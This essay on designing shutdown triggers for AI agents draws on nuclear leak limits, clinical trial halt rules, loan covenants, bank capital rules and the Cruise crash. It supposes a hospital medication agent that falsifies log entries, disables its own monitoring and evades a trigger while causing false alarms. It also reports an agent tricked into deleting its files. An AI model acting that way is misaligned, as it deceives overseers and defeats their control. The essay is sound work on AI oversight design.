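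The nuclear rules limit unidentified leakage, meaning water loss that nobody can account for, to one gallon a minute. Above that limit, the operator must find the source or eventually shut down, even if nobody has shown that the leak is dangerous. A hospital could treat its log entries the same way by counting the safety checks that the agent recorded but the checking program didn't. If the number of unexplained entries exceeded a set limit, the agent would stop, whatever anyone believed about its motives. The hospital would need to set that limit more carefully than the NRC set its own in 1973, because a limit chosen to suit the hospital's existing software could be forty times too high.

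The comparison fails on concealment. At Davis-Besse, only people had a reason to hide the boric acid, whereas an AI agent that alters its own log can lower the count on which its shutdown depends. The hospital's count is therefore useful only if the second record comes from a program the agent can't write to and someone other than the agent compares the two records.

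## Stopping rules in clinical trials and the Gelsinger case

FirstEnergy could keep Davis-Besse running because nobody had established that the reactor leaked. A clinical trial produces evidence on a schedule, because its protocol (written plan) sets the dates of blood tests and follow-up visits, but the people who read the results want the trial to continue. Large trials that compare two treatments guard against this with statistical boundaries and an independent board. Small early trials, which mostly test whether a treatment is safe, often have a toxicity rule that halts the trial after one or two bad reactions. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in 1999 in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial had such a rule, and according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the investigators had broken it before he died.

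### Who sees the results

The sponsor of a trial is the company or person who starts it and takes responsibility for it. If a sponsor could check the results at any time and decide when to stop, it could stop on a day when chance had favoured its drug, or continue after bad results in the hope that they would improve. Fixing the stopping rule before the first patient enrols prevents the sponsor from choosing a threshold to suit the results.

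The sponsor also usually agrees not to see the interim results, which compare the treatments while the trial is still running. A sponsor that knew its drug was slightly behind might change the trial to help the drug. Doctors who knew the drug was ahead might stop enrolling patients because they could be given the older treatment. The results therefore go to a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which will replace a 2006 version once final, notes that this committee is often the only group that sees the accumulating results by treatment. The committee should see benefits as well as side effects, because it can't judge one without the other.

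The trial's sponsor sets up the data monitoring board, though the guidance says the board should be independent of the sponsor. American regulations require a board only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

### Five looks at the data

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive, which means declaring a difference between treatments that are equally good. They divide the observed difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, and declare a difference if the result, called z, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. These thresholds keep the chance of a false positive at 5% only if the researchers test the data only once.

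Each extra look at the data increases the risk of a false positive. With evenly spaced looks and the same 1.96 threshold each time, the risk is 8% after two looks, 11% after three and 14% after five. Across five separate experiments, it would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The risk for one trial with five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier patients' data, so the results tend to agree.

In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction that requires much stronger evidence at early looks at the data. For five looks, the z-score threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%.

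| Look | Share of the data | z needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients, half of them on a new drug, and the board reviews the results after every 200. At the second review there are 200 patients in each group, and 50 have died on the old treatment against 32 on the new one. The death rates are 25% and 16%, a difference of 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 4 points, so z is 2.23. That would have counted as a success in a trial with a single planned review, but the board's stopping rule requires 3.23 at this point, so the board lets the trial continue.

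At the third look each group has 300 patients, and the death rates haven't changed, with 75 deaths against 48. The standard error has fallen to 3.3 points, which raises z to 2.73, just above the boundary of 2.63. The board can now recommend stopping the trial and offering everyone the new drug. Between the second and third looks, nine more patients died on the old treatment than on the new one. Trial designers accept the harm of waiting in order to avoid adopting drugs that don't work.

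### How binding the rules are

The board only recommends, and the sponsor decides. The board may also depart from the stopping boundary, for example because it wants longer follow-up before it trusts a benefit or is worried about a side effect. The Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a trade press report, says the FDA's final guidance on trials that change course according to a plan accepts that a committee's recommendations may deviate from the expected algorithm.

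A board raises the risk of a false positive if it declares success before the drug has crossed the boundary for benefit, but not if it continues the trial after that point. Many trials also have a futility boundary, for stopping when the drug has little chance of succeeding. A board can override it without raising the risk of a false positive only if the statisticians calculated the other boundaries without assuming that the trial would stop there. Stopping for harm generally takes less evidence than stopping for benefit, according to E9, the statistical guidance of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators.

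Toxicity rules in early trials usually leave less room for judgment, because the protocol can require a halt after a single event. Someone must still decide whether the event triggers the rule. In a letter to one sponsor, the FDA said the sponsor was responsible for having a safety committee in place to make that decision.

### The rule in the Pennsylvania trial

The trial tested a gene therapy for a shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. Without enough of it, ammonia can build up and cause coma and death. The researchers put a working copy of the gene into a disabled virus and infused it into the liver's blood supply. They planned to treat six groups of three adults, giving each group a higher dose than the one before.

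James Wilson directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was the trial's sponsor. Mark Batshaw was an expert on the disease, and Steven Raper, a surgeon, cared for the participants in hospital. Wilson later told the FDA that he was the sponsor and was responsible for oversight. The agency replied that he had also signed the form that made him an investigator.

The protocol graded toxic reactions on a scale adapted from chemotherapy trials. According to a letter to Wilson from the FDA (2002), if two patients had Grade II reactions, the trial would go on hold until the researchers, the review boards of two hospitals and the FDA all accepted an explanation. The trial would also halt if a single patient had a reaction of Grade III or worse. Kathryn Zoon, an FDA official, said in PBS News Hour's *Questions and Answers with Dr. Kathy Zoon* (1999) that the investigators had to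 stop, call the agency, and then either enrol nobody else or give a very good reason why it was safe to continue.

The stopping rule in the Gelsinger trial was a better shutdown trigger than most proposed for AI, because a laboratory measured the evidence, the threshold was a number, and outsiders had a say in whether the trial restarted. But the outsiders learned of a reaction only when the investigators told them.

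### What happened to earlier patients

On 25 June 1998 a participant had a Grade III liver reaction, with one enzyme at 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. According to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), all four patients in the fourth dose group had Grade III liver reactions. The group had four patients instead of three because the FDA had required an extra one after one of these reactions.

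The rule worked in part. The FDA acknowledges that Wilson discussed some of the Grade III cases with the agency, which allowed another patient after each of those reports. He also offered explanations for some cases based on the patients' medical histories. But according to the 2000 notice, the trial continued after five other patients had unexplained Grade III reactions. Two had raised liver enzymes and three had fevers. By 2002 the agency based its charge under the halt rule on only two liver cases.

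The researchers promised in the consent form to discuss each group's results with the FDA before raising the dose. They sent a report on the fourth group, but according to the FDA they moved to the fifth without the conversation or spoken permission that had preceded every earlier increase. They had also revised the protocol section containing the halt rule. The revised versions date from July and November 1998, the first within weeks of the June reaction. Wilson never submitted them to the FDA, so the agency held him to the old rule. Its letters don't describe the new wording, and the revision may have been innocent.

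The university's own review board had to approve the trial again every year. It relied on Wilson's reports.

| Report to the board | What Wilson reported | What the FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | No participant had an adverse effect | All three participants had Grade I or II reactions |
| August 1998 | No significant toxicity from the treatment | A Grade III liver reaction seven weeks earlier |
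| August 1999 | No serious adverse effects, and all participants "have remained well" | Grade III reactions in six participants |

The 1998 report misled by selecting facts. It stated that 55.5% of participants had raised liver enzymes at less than 1.5 times the normal limit, but omitted the patient at 7.9 times. A table of reactions covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, but one patient's enzymes reached Grade III by the fourth day. Wilson pointed out that he had sent the board correct figures a year later. The FDA answered that by then the board had already had to decide whether to keep raising the dose without those figures. The FDA also found that his covering letters still denied any significant toxicity.

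### Gelsinger's death and the investigators' answers

Gelsinger joined the sixth group, which received the highest dose. The protocol required an ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre. Three days before the infusion his level was 114, and the day before it was 91. The researchers had earlier raised the limit from 50 but left the change off the list of revisions they gave the review board. Gelsinger received the virus on 13 September 1999. His immune system reacted violently, several organs failed, and he died four days later. The institute then halted the trial.

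The institute gave its first formal answer in *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000), published in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac. It admitted that it sent toxicity data on two participants late, in January 1999 instead of the previous October and November, and that it should have discussed the data with the FDA before proceeding. But it noted that the FDA had held these reports for more than six months when it approved the sixth group in August 1999. It also said there was no evidence linking Gelsinger's ammonia level to his death.

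The FDA suspended all of the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000 and sent a harsher warning letter in March. Wilson replied that the institute didn't agree with every statement in the letter but "will not enumerate areas of disagreement" (*Wilson lays out plan in response to FDA*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). In 2001 he conceded that the consent form should have warned later participants about the liver reactions.

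The Justice Department settled its civil claims in February 2005. According to its announcement, reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac as *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), the government alleged that the trial had produced toxic reactions that should have ended it, that the researchers had misrepresented the findings to the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the review boards, and that participants hadn't given properly informed consent. The university and Children's National Medical Center, where Batshaw had worked, paid just over $1 million between them. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and all three researchers accepted supervision of their clinical work. The researchers and both institutions admitted none of the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been lawful and appropriate.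 No court ruled on whether the researchers had broken the halt rule.

In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009) went further than the settlement required, writing that a number of the allegations "had merit" and accepting full responsibility, though he denied that anyone had meant to withhold information. His first lesson was that a protocol is a contract that researchers must follow strictly and literally. He explained that ammonia levels fluctuate in this disease and that the clinicians had thought the excess over the protocol's limit medically unimportant. They may have been right, but they had no discretion under the protocol to make that judgment.

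It is uncertain whether obeying the halt rule would have saved Gelsinger. The liver reactions in earlier patients had passed, and Wilson describes the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger as unlike anything the team had seen in the other participants. A woman who received the same dose before him had only fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary laboratory abnormalities. The FDA might well have allowed a restart after a halt in 1998, since it later approved the sixth group when it already had some of the evidence. But a proper halt would have given both review boards the liver results while they could still have lowered the dose or required a more candid consent form. Gelsinger could then have decided whether to take part knowing what had happened to the earlier patients.

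### What an AI trigger could borrow

A hospital could copy the idea of a judge with no stake in continuing. Wilson had founded a gene therapy company, Genovo, and both he and the university owned shares in it. The university had limited him to non-voting shares amounting to less than 30% of the company, made him give up royalties and set up two committees to oversee the relationship. He concluded that these measures had failed to remove the suspicion of bias, and recommended that nobody with a financial conflict should conduct or audit a trial. He also admitted that wanting professional recognition influences scientists' decisions. The university's outside panel advised in its *Report of Independent Panel* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000) that ethicists involved in decisions shouldn't report to the institute's director. A hospital's judge shouldn't report to the executive who runs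 the AI agent, either.

The evidence should go straight to that judge. The Pennsylvania investigators had the laboratory results, but the review board had to wait for an annual letter. If the hospital's judge received both sets of records directly, the managers could still dispute the eleven false entries, but they couldn't leave them out of a report.

If the hospital set a weekly limit on unexplained log entries, modelled on the reactor's leakage limit, it would also need to allow for repeated checks. Suppose harmless software faults produce an average of two such entries a week, at random. A trigger set at six entries would have a 1.7% chance of going off in any one week, but a 58% chance of going off at least once in a year. Raising it to eight cuts the yearly chance to about 6%. The eleven entries that the pharmacist found would have set off either trigger. In practice, faults tend to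 come in bursts, so the hospital would have to work out its threshold from its own records.

This method works only for events that happen often enough to count. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and from that the trial's false positive rate. If the medication agent disables its own monitoring once, there is no comparison group and no known rate at which harmless agents do the same. Nobody can calculate a boundary for such an event, or work out from that one event how likely the alarm is to be real.

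A single case can sometimes be enough to judge that a drug caused harm. The FDA gives the example of agranulocytosis, a collapse in certain white blood cells. A heart attack in an elderly patient is much harder to interpret because elderly people also have heart attacks without the drug, so the agency wants an independent group to compare the totals between treatments. An operator could sort its evidence about an AI system in the same way. It could count false log entries, which ordinary faults also produce, and halt the system at once for an action that ordinary faults almost never produce, such as using a stolen password to switch off an alarm.

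The toxicity rule fits that second sort of evidence better because it requires a halt first and an explanation afterwards. The O'Brien-Fleming boundaries would be the wrong model, since they require the most proof at the start, when an operator knows least about its system. There is also a reason to apply the toxicity rule more strictly to AI. Patients differ, so one person's bad reaction may be a poor guide to the next person's, but a hospital may run hundreds of copies of the same model, and whatever led one of them to disable an alarm is probably present in all the others.

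## Loan covenants and bank capital rules

Davis-Besse and the Pennsylvania trial are single cases, and both became famous because they went wrong. Corporate lending has a larger and more ordinary record. Thousands of companies have signed loans with numerical triggers. The listed ones publish their accounts every quarter, so researchers can see how many borrowers come close to a trigger, whether they cross it and what happens next.

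A loan covenant is a promise a borrower makes to the lender in addition to repaying the money. Many covenants set a limit on a figure in the borrower's accounts. A company might promise to keep its current ratio at 1.5 or more, which means its cash, unsold stock and unpaid customer bills must be worth at least one and a half times the debts it owes within a year. If the ratio falls to 1.48, the company is in breach even if it has made every payment on time. The lender may then demand the whole loan back at once and cancel any credit the company hasn't used.

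A loan covenant sets the numerical test for a breach in advance, and the lender, which decides whether to enforce it, has its own money at risk. However, the lender relies on the borrower to prepare the accounts and report a breach.

### Borrowers just above the line

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested whether managers adjust their accounts to avoid breaching loan covenants. They used Dealscan, a database of corporate loans, to measure how far each borrower was from its covenant threshold. Unusually many borrowers were just above the threshold and unusually few just below it, whereas the number should change smoothly across the threshold if nobody managed the figures.

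A borrower can meet a covenant's threshold without becoming any safer. Suppose a company has $14.8 million in short-term assets and $10 million in short-term debts, a ratio of 1.48, which is below the threshold. On the last day of the quarter it pays $2 million of its bills early, leaving $12.8 million in assets and $8 million in debts. The ratio is now 1.6 and the company is no longer in breach, although it is no richer. A company can also comply by improving its finances, for example by persuading its owners to put in more money. The clustering shows that borrowers care about the threshold, but not which of these methods they used.

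Twenty years later, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the study in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* and got consistent results, though these depended somewhat on how finely they divided the distances from the threshold. The pattern also held for 2000 to 2019, but not for the most common financial covenants. One possible reason is that contracts define those covenants differently. Many limit debt relative to earnings, but "debt" can mean total debt in one contract and only long-term debt in another. Researchers who apply one definition to every loan will misplace the thresholds, which could hide a cluster. Borrowers may also have less control over these ratios.

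Breaches are common even though borrowers try to avoid them. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied 499 companies with a current-ratio covenant and 1,100 with a covenant on net worth, which is what a company owns minus what it owes. Between 1994 and 2005, 37% of the companies with a current-ratio covenant breached it at least once, as did 31% of those with a net-worth covenant. Lenders had set the thresholds, on average, only about one standard deviation from the borrowers' starting figures, so an ordinary bad year could cause a breach.

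### What a breach costs the borrower

Lenders rarely call in a loan after a breach, but Chava and Roberts found that breaches often have serious consequences for the borrower. After a breach, a company's investment fell by about 1% of its capital stock per quarter, to 13% below its usual level. Dichev and Skinner had doubted that breaches could have serious consequences when they were so frequent.

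Companies that breach a covenant are often in trouble anyway and might have cut investment without pressure from their lenders. Chava and Roberts therefore compared companies on either side of the threshold. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion is much like one with $1.05 billion, except that the first company's lender can threaten to end the loan. The fall in investment was nearly the same when they looked only at companies within 20% of their threshold.

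The clustering is a problem for this comparison because, if skilful managers move their companies above the line, those left below may differ in ways that also affect investment. Chava and Roberts checked for unusual accounting adjustments and found that they didn't change the result, but they describe measures of such adjustments as noisy.

Lenders said they respond to a covenant breach in several ways short of ending the loan. They charge fees, raise the interest rate, ask for more collateral, or require monthly or even weekly reports instead of quarterly ones. Some "advise" the company to spend less. When the restaurant company Chart House broke two covenants in 2003, its lenders waived the breach, and the company put off remodelling its restaurants while talks continued. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) found that after a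 breach, more chief executives left, and companies made fewer acquisitions and reduced their debt.

The effect depended heavily on the borrower's relationship with the lender. After a breach, investment fell by 1.7% of capital per quarter at companies that had never dealt with the lender before, but by only 0.2% at companies with a long-standing lender. Chava and Roberts think that a borrower with a good reputation gives its lender less reason to intervene. Such leniency is sensible if the reputation is deserved. But the NRC also trusted FirstEnergy because of its reputation, and a hospital's insurer might be lenient with an AI agent after three years without an incident.

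### The defence of waivers

Lenders may waive most breaches because a tight covenant is supposed to start a negotiation, and they threaten to end the loan only to get the borrower to negotiate. Frequent waivers can still make it look as if the lender never meant to enforce the covenant.

The power to waive breaches can let a lender intervene earlier. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers, ten of which are heading for serious trouble. A tight threshold would catch nine of the ten, along with 25 healthy companies that had a bad quarter. A loose one would catch four troubled companies and two healthy ones. If every breach ended the loan, the lender would probably choose the loose threshold to avoid cutting off 25 good customers. If it can grant waivers, it can set the tight threshold, examine all 34 companies in breach and excuse the healthy ones.

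Loan agreements are often renegotiated, usually for reasons other than a breach. Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 agreements signed by listed American companies between 1996 and 2005 in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*. Of the agreements meant to last more than a year, over 90% had their amount, interest rate or duration renegotiated before they expired. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were related to a breach or a missed payment. More often, the borrower's finances had changed, or credit had become cheaper or more expensive elsewhere. A later paper by Roberts, *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated every nine months.

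Roberts and Sufi recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan, and ignored any that left the amount, rate and duration unchanged. They would not have counted a lender that simply waived a broken covenant, so the 18% figure doesn't measure how often lenders excuse a breach. They report that nearly every amendment comes with a fee. They also report that where several lenders share a loan, a simple majority can usually grant a waiver, while a change in the interest rate or collateral often needs the consent of all of them.

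There is some evidence that lenders grant waivers sensibly. According to *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations*, companies that renegotiated earned their shareholders 13% more over the next three years than similar companies that didn't, and the effect was strongest for waivers and for changes to interest rates and covenants. But lenders know more about their borrowers than the researchers do, and they may have granted waivers to companies that were about to recover anyway. In that case, the waivers would explain less of the difference, but the lenders would still have chosen well, since the point of the negotiation is to pick those companies.

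The defence applies only partly to a hospital. A lender that wrongly excuses a borrower loses its own money, but when a hospital wrongly excuses its medication agent, patients and insurers bear much of the loss. A lender can also usually examine a company while it keeps trading, because a weak business tends to lose value over months. An agent that skips drug checks could injure someone the same afternoon. The hospital could still use a tight trigger, as long as the agent stays off during the talks.

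### A law that also binds the regulator

A lender can choose to do nothing when a borrower breaches a covenant. Congress tried to deny bank regulators the same choice after critics accused them of acting too slowly during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when public deposit insurance had to cover the losses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls.

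Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The law sorts banks into five categories by the ratio of their capital to their assets. Risky loans are weighted more heavily than safe assets in the risk-based ratio, while all assets are weighted equally in the leverage ratio. The table gives the thresholds in force in 2011 and omits a third, similar ratio.

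| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restriction under this rule |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
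| Critically undercapitalised | Any | Any, if tangible equity is 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally close it within 90 days |

A bank has to pass every test to count as adequately capitalised, so doing well on one ratio can't make up for failing another. For example, a bank with 9% risk-based capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised.

A critically undercapitalised bank may stay open past the 90-day limit only if its main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both agree that another course would cost the insurance fund less in the long run, and both document their reasons. The FDIC runs that fund, so Congress gave a veto over delay to the agency that would have to pay for it. The hospital's insurer would have a similar veto if the hospital and the developer needed its consent to cancel their trigger.

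### Why the rule acted late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first serious test. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
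| Dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in either kind of trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, though the rule's main purpose was to prevent such losses. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those at the 25 banks that failed without first entering one of the three categories.

The 569 banks in these figures don't include those that raised new capital to stay above the line, and the rule may have worked best on those banks. Regulators told GAO that the rule did encourage banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, but that it wasn't designed for a collapse as sudden as that of 2008. GAO couldn't say how much the rule had saved because it didn't know how many banks would have failed under the old system, but it found that the rule hadn't prevented heavy losses.

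The rule's main weakness was that it relied on capital, which falls when a bank records a loss. That may be long after its borrowers have stopped paying. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, so the compulsory steps began too late to save much. GAO found that bad loans and a shortage of ready cash were important predictors of failure, and were better than capital at identifying the banks that failed without triggering the rule.

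More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for over a year. The law allowed regulators to respond to such warnings by downgrading a bank for unsafe practices, or by demanding a plan to correct bad management or poor lending. But they used these powers inconsistently, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until a bank's final days. The law required them to act on the slow indicator but let them decide whether to act on the fast ones. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position on 27 June, when they had an early warning but no rule requiring them to stop.

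Before the law passed, GAO had proposed a broader rule that would compel regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Its *Bank Supervision* judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. GAO's 2011 report again recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to change the system. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed a ratio based on loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, which could warn depositors as well as regulators. Somebody would still have to decide which loans have gone bad, and the bank makes that judgement first.

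In a joint review, the agencies' own inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, was a thrift (a type of savings bank) regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In spring 2008 IndyMac relied on deposits brought in by brokers, and held $6.3 billion of them on 11 May, according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*. It needed to stay above the 10% capital threshold for well-capitalised banks, because below that it would have needed a waiver from the FDIC to accept more brokered deposits.

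The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes what happened. IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the accounts for the quarter ending 31 March and proposed corrections that would have put IndyMac's capital ratio below 10%. On 9 May, IndyMac's chief executive, a partner at the auditor and the OTS's regional director held a conference call. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could count money arriving in May as if it had arrived in March, and the director agreed. The bank's parent company paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to reach 10%. Without that money, the ratio would have been 9.98%, according to American Banker.

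The regional director approved this without asking for documents. Accounting rules might have allowed it if, before the quarter ended, the parent had given IndyMac a binding promise to pay. A senior OTS official first told the investigators that such a promise existed, but later reported that it didn't. The auditor had never seen a backdated contribution before and accepted this one solely because the regulator had.

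On 20 June the OTS gave IndyMac its worst rating, and on 11 July it closed the bank. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The OTS's director argued that the $18 million was a "relatively small factor" in the failure, and that the brokered deposits were already shrinking. He was probably right about the cause, since $18 million could hardly have rescued a bank with losses that large. An OTS spokesman went further, calling such cases a matter of "a piece of paper in a file" (International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*).

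Falling below the 10% line would not have required anyone to close IndyMac, but the bank would have needed a waiver from the FDIC, which had to pay if the bank failed. The FDIC might have granted the waiver, but IndyMac and its regulator avoided having to ask by backdating $18 million by six weeks.

The investigators found backdating at five other thrifts. At one, a senior OTS official had ordered it to help the thrift meet a higher capital requirement that the OTS had imposed. At another, the OTS objected but let the entry stand when the managers went ahead. The OTS discovered the other three cases afterwards and made only one of those thrifts correct its accounts, although the deadline for corrections had passed for one of the other two. Examiners later found accounting errors that had understated one thrift's capital, so it would have been above the capital threshold without backdating.

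Six cases don't show that the practice was common. The OTS found the other five after identifying 82 amended reports that raised a thrift's capital. But two of the six had a senior supervisor's approval in advance, which the 1991 law was supposed to make unnecessary. Congress had required regulators to act on a bank's reported capital but left them influence over how the bank calculated it.

### What binding changed

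Covenants strengthened lenders' bargaining position even though lenders seldom used their strongest power, which was to call in the loan. Once a company breached a covenant, a lender that had only been able to complain about its spending could ask for concessions in return for leaving the loan in place.

About 73% of the loan agreements that Roberts and Sufi studied had a pricing grid, which changes the interest rate when the borrower's finances change, without any decision by the lender. A typical grid adds a quarter of a percentage point when debt rises by an amount equal to half a year's earnings. The higher rate gives a borrower whose finances have worsened a reason to open talks, when it would otherwise prefer to leave the contract alone. Similarly, a hospital has a reason to investigate quickly if its AI agent is already off, whereas it would gain from delay if the agent kept running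 until the investigation ended.

The banking rule made it harder for regulators to delay by setting a date and requiring a second agency's signature to go past it. But that deadline applied only at the end of a bank's decline. A shutdown trigger needs a deadline that applies from the first reliable sign of trouble, such as the false log entries.

Both systems also gave people a reason to manipulate the measured number. Regulators can detect this by checking whether results cluster just below the limit. In the hospital example, the limit is six unexplained log entries a week, and harmless faults cause two on average. A single hospital would expect about two weeks a year with exactly five entries and fewer than one with exactly six, which is too little data to show manipulation. A regulator that collected a year of reports from 200 such hospitals would expect about 375 weeks with five entries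 and 125 with six. If it received 470 with five and 30 with six, some hospitals would almost certainly be explaining away the sixth entry to avoid reaching the limit.

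## How triggers can be gamed and how a clause can be drafted against it

If a hospital's AI system must be shut down after a sixth false log entry in a week, the hospital can game the trigger by explaining away the sixth entry. The developer, the regulator, outsiders and perhaps the AI system itself may also want to prevent a halt that should happen or force one that shouldn't. Each controls different evidence, so a clause that stops one from gaming the trigger may not stop the others.

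### Who games a trigger, and how

The operator has the most ways to game a trigger, because it runs the system and keeps most of the records. It can look for problems less, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. A hospital, for example, might compare the agent's log with the checking program's records every quarter instead of every day, and blame a staff shortage. An operator can also relabel what it finds, calling an attempt a software fault or part of a test. The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act would encourage operators to call attempts tests.

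The operator can also split one event into several. If the trigger is six unexplained entries in a week, the eleven that the pharmacist found exceed it. But the hospital could count each ward separately and report five in surgery, four in cardiology and two in the emergency department. It could also choose which day the counting week ends. Or it can admit that it has met the trigger and seek a waiver. Because a waiver leaves a record, the operator will probably try the less visible methods first. It may never need a waiver if it judges for itself whether the trigger has been met, as under the EU AI Act's duty to suspend.

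The developer often holds the records that would show what happened, such as the model's inputs and outputs and any reports of the same fault from other customers. It can call these records confidential, send a summary instead, or update the model so that nobody can reproduce the fault. Perez notes that the developer, the operator and the user each know part of the risk and the harm, and that the law gives them no way to combine their accounts.

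A regulator can delay a halt, and has a reason to, because people will see the hospital ward it closes but not the injury it prevents. A regulator may also help the operator avoid meeting the trigger, as IndyMac's supervisor did.

A rival supplier, an extortionist or an angry employee could game the trigger by planting false evidence to force an outage, and the more reliable the trigger, the better this works. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also target the shutdown equipment itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, but only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

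If the AI system knows the trigger and has aims of its own, it has reason to avoid leaving evidence that people would recognise. It also has reason to cause false alarms, because staff who have seen many of them will stop taking alarms seriously. Perez reviews experiments in which models interfered with their own oversight, but stresses that the tests were artificial and that nobody knows how often this happens in real use.

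### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The crash that ended this service is a useful case because of what the company did with evidence against its own system. It was not a caught attempt, since the car deceived nobody.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop, and didn't detect her underneath. The car then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging and seriously injuring her.

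Cruise later commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The programmer Dan Luu published notes on the firm's report that trace the next day almost hour by hour. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. At 12:40 p.m. the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and the chief operating officer said no. By then Cruise was briefing officials. According to the findings Cruise released, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those briefings, including some of the people giving them. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself".

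| Date in 2023 | Who received it | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | A video that froze or went black at key moments, and no mention of the dragging |
| 3 October, morning | DMV and California Highway Patrol | A video that ended at the first stop, by the DMV's account, and no mention of the dragging |
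| 3 October, afternoon | NHTSA | The full video, then a written report that left out the dragging |
| 11 October | NHTSA | A second written report that left it out |
| 13 October | DMV | The full video, which the DMV had asked for |
| 3 November | NHTSA | The first written report that described the dragging |

Cruise's employees say they played the full video to the DMV but a poor connection disrupted it. At another meeting on 3 October the video worked, and San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the dragging and asked about it. Cruise's plan therefore depended on the video playing properly. The second written report omitted the dragging because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it, after checking for updates, that it needed to be included.

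The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted Cruise's commercial service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but the request would not delay the suspension. To restart, it had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. In response, Cruise said it had shared information with regulators, including video, CBS News reported.

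Cruise then stopped its cars across the country, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of them to update the software, Newsday reported. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). The federal penalties were small by comparison. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million over the two incomplete reports. That November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision in exchange for deferred prosecution.

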